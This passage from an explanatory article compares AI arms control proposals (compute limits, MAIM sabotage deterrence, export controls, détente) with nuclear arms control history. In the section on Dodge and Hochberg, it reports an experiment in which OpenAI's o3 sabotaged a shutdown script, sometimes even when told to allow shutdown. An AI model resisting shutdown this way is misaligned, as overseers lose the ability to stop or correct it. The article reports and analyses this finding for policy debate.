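Baker's approach answers much of the dead-zone objection, because Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors must see the information he wants the chips to conceal, so the dispute is partly about engineering. Baker drew on early research suggesting that such mechanisms were feasible, but said they needed more development. He also acknowledged that governments were less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons. By "manageable" he means that negotiators have overcome similarly difficult problems before, which doesn't guarantee that they will want to do so again.

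His system also could not find a stolen copy of a finished model. Any limit on compute would have to fall as developers learned to do more with fewer chips, so it might cover a few giant data centers at first but eventually have to cover ordinary businesses, whose owners would object more.

Two treaty proposals rely on such limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would set a compute threshold above which developers must accept audits of their models, security and management. It would also let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances altogether but leave people the safe AI applications they already have. That is shrewd, since voters would miss a tool they use at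 work more than a cure nobody has found yet. But investors have paid for products that don't exist yet, so they would still have reason to fight the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe propose something more modest, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They note that American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets were once launched in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets were still above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Members of the cartel might similarly require military AI to run on separate hardware or carry a digital watermark. This could make an arms race in autonomous weapons easier to limit, but it would not address the risk of a civilian company losing control of a superintelligence.

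Researchers at RAND doubt that any one approach from nuclear policy suits all of AI. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests treating AI that poses little risk like the internet, and AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain more like genetic engineering. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) finds that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it for good. He thinks that in the long run, controlling the things someone would need to cause harm with a model will matter more than controlling the model itself. For a model that could help someone make a virus, that might mean checking who orders the DNA.

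### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, proposed MAIM, a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A state that rushes to build superintelligence may lose control of it, which would endanger every other state.
2. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals, which endangers them too.
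3. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to fail or succeed.
4. They have the means, because spies can spoil a training run, hackers can attack a data center, and missiles can destroy one.
5. A state that expects sabotage has little reason to make the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already close to this situation. MAIM is less like MAD than its name suggests. It requires a state to strike first, before any harm has occurred, because of what it believes its rival is about to build, whereas a state under MAD retaliates after an attack that everyone can see.

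MAIM is closer to an idea that the United States considered and rejected between 1945 and 1949, which was to use force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe write that several American generals wanted to do this, and that even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, called for the United States to threaten war. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about the Soviet program. The public was also tired of war. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible information about Soviet progress might have rallied support for an attack. This is an uncomfortable precedent for MAIM, which needs good intelligence above all.

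Detection is hard because an important advance may be a better algorithm that nobody outside the company can see. A state could miss such an advance and act too late, or attack over one that never happened. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states need not depend on spies alone, since the threat of sabotage gives them leverage to demand inspections. That is an advantage over a treaty that relies on goodwill, but inspections are a form of verification, so MAIM doesn't avoid that problem.

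States must also decide what would justify an attack. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a precise red line makes a threat more believable but also shows the rival how far it can safely go. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from ordinary uses, so that nobody destroys a data center that only serves consumers. But the same data center can both train a new model and answer customers' questions, so AI's everyday benefits help hide the most dangerous projects.

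The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Mueller thinks large attacks are fairly easy to deter because the victim would know who was responsible and might respond with nuclear weapons. Covert attacks are much harder to deter, and a small conflict can grow. Under the proposal, rivals should reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a ladder of responses, from spying up to missile strikes, and by building data centers far from cities. But a state might instead protect its data centers by placing them near civilians, which Mueller notes would make escalation seem more likely and so discourage attacks.

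Mueller also points out that a state losing the AI race might accept the loss of its own AI program in exchange for destroying its rival's, like a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. This makes the laggard's threat of sabotage believable, as MAIM requires. But it also means the leader can't deter sabotage just by threatening to sabotage the laggard's program in return, and has to threaten something worse.

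James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts that losing would be as bad as MAIM assumes. He thinks AI is unlikely to make it possible to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single attack, because nobody could test one and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. A state that can still retaliate has less need to risk a war over a data center. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe. He advises the United States not to oversell what AI will do for its military power, but concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

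Israel bombed what was very likely a secret Syrian reactor, and American and Israeli forces struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, as AI Frontiers notes. But Syria and Iran, unlike China and the United States, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these attacks offer little evidence of how MAIM would work between China and the United States.

### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, want the United States to stay ahead rather than rely on treaties or a balance of threats. It would do this by moving as fast as possible and denying China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the means to catch up.

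They argue mainly that a treaty would bind only one side. American courts would enforce it at home, they say, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. China is also behind in AI models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains from anything that slows the leader. They add that inspectors could never tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, because the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design proteins.

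They have some historical support. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the other powers let it happen. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. But that treaty had no inspections. Across the three American-Russian missile treaties with extensive verification, Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating, over a missile that Russia was developing. The United States detected it and eventually left the treaty. Undiscovered cheating would not appear in his record, but the contrast suggests good inspections matter even when the other government is untrustworthy.

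Dodge and Hochberg's own strategy also needs a kind of verification. They write that computing time, model weights and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped, yet they want strict controls on hardware, cloud services, software and the movement of skilled people. They describe smugglers who allegedly lied about where servers with restricted chips were going, and at least eleven Chinese organizations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. Tracking chips through a hostile country's smuggling networks should be harder than counting them in data centers it has agreed to open. Their best reply is that export controls can slow a rival even if they leak, whereas a treaty that only one side obeys leaves that side worse off than no treaty.

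They have less of an answer on loss of control. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in seven of 100. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that AI is developing "a mind of their own", in layman's terms, and that controlling its spread is extremely important. But keeping chips from China does not make an American model any easier to shut down, and going as fast as possible leaves less time to find out how. (Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section of the article that contains this passage, as a note at the end discloses.)

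### The case for détente

Dodge and Hochberg believe China wants rules on AI because it is behind. If they are right, the United States may be able to get something in return for accepting rules. Ferguson's call for an early détente, a deliberate easing of tension between rivals, rests partly on this hope, although the Soviet Union agreed to nuclear limits only after it had caught up with the United States.

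The first of those limits came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, cites SALT as proof that even bitter rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake. The group admits that the agreements did not really shrink the arsenals but says they prepared the way for treaties that did.

The history of nuclear verification suggests that AI arms control should start with a limit each side can check on its own, even if it is not the most important one. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in SALT because it feared spying, so in 1972 each side relied on its own satellites. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at its missile sites. If negotiators had insisted on such inspections in 1972, they would probably have got no agreement.

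SALT is also a warning about choosing what to limit. The 1972 agreement capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides then fitted many of their missiles with several warheads. A cap on compute could similarly push developers to put more effort into algorithms, which are harder to count.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that it may be too early for formal limits. It recommends borrowing confidence-building measures from the Cold War, which make each side's actions easier to understand without limiting its weapons. Governments could, for example, be more open about their military AI research. Such steps require little and could correct the kind of mistake that produced the missile gap, but they would not stop a government that understood its rival and still chose to race.

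Another obstacle to détente is that cooperation on safety needs trust. In a study that Hatz reviews, Ding found that sharing complicated nuclear safety technology required close technical work, in which each side risked revealing sensitive information. Mueller thinks planners shouldn't assume today's hostility will last. He observes that in many forecasts, AI transforms the world within a few years while relations between Washington and Beijing stay exactly as they are.

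### Arms control in late 2026

Most of the arms control agreements that began with SALT are no longer in force. New START, the last of them, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed, as had those in 2015 and 2022. That treaty remains in force and its inspectors can still work, but countries without nuclear weapons have less reason to believe the nuclear powers will keep their promise on disarmament.

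The end of these agreements weakens the nuclear record as a model for AI, though not for the reason the bright-side argument would suggest. They ended largely because relations between Washington and Moscow collapsed and because Washington wanted any new limits to cover China as well. Nuclear weapons have no more commercial benefits than they had in 1972 or 1987, so restraint can evidently be lost without any new benefit to tempt people away from it.

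In late 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The promise was easy to make because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and nobody can check whether it is being kept.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It could help if an AI system attacked networks in one country and that country's government suspected the other, because the two governments could compare what they knew before responding. The United States and China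 agreed on their channel without a scare comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, which prompted the 1963 link.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November) reports that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

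Neither government announced a limit on compute or the training of more capable models, and neither offered to let the other's inspectors in. Even the agreement Bessent described doesn't specify what taking part would mean. An officer who has four seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI is taking part in the decision, and so is one who spends an hour checking it.
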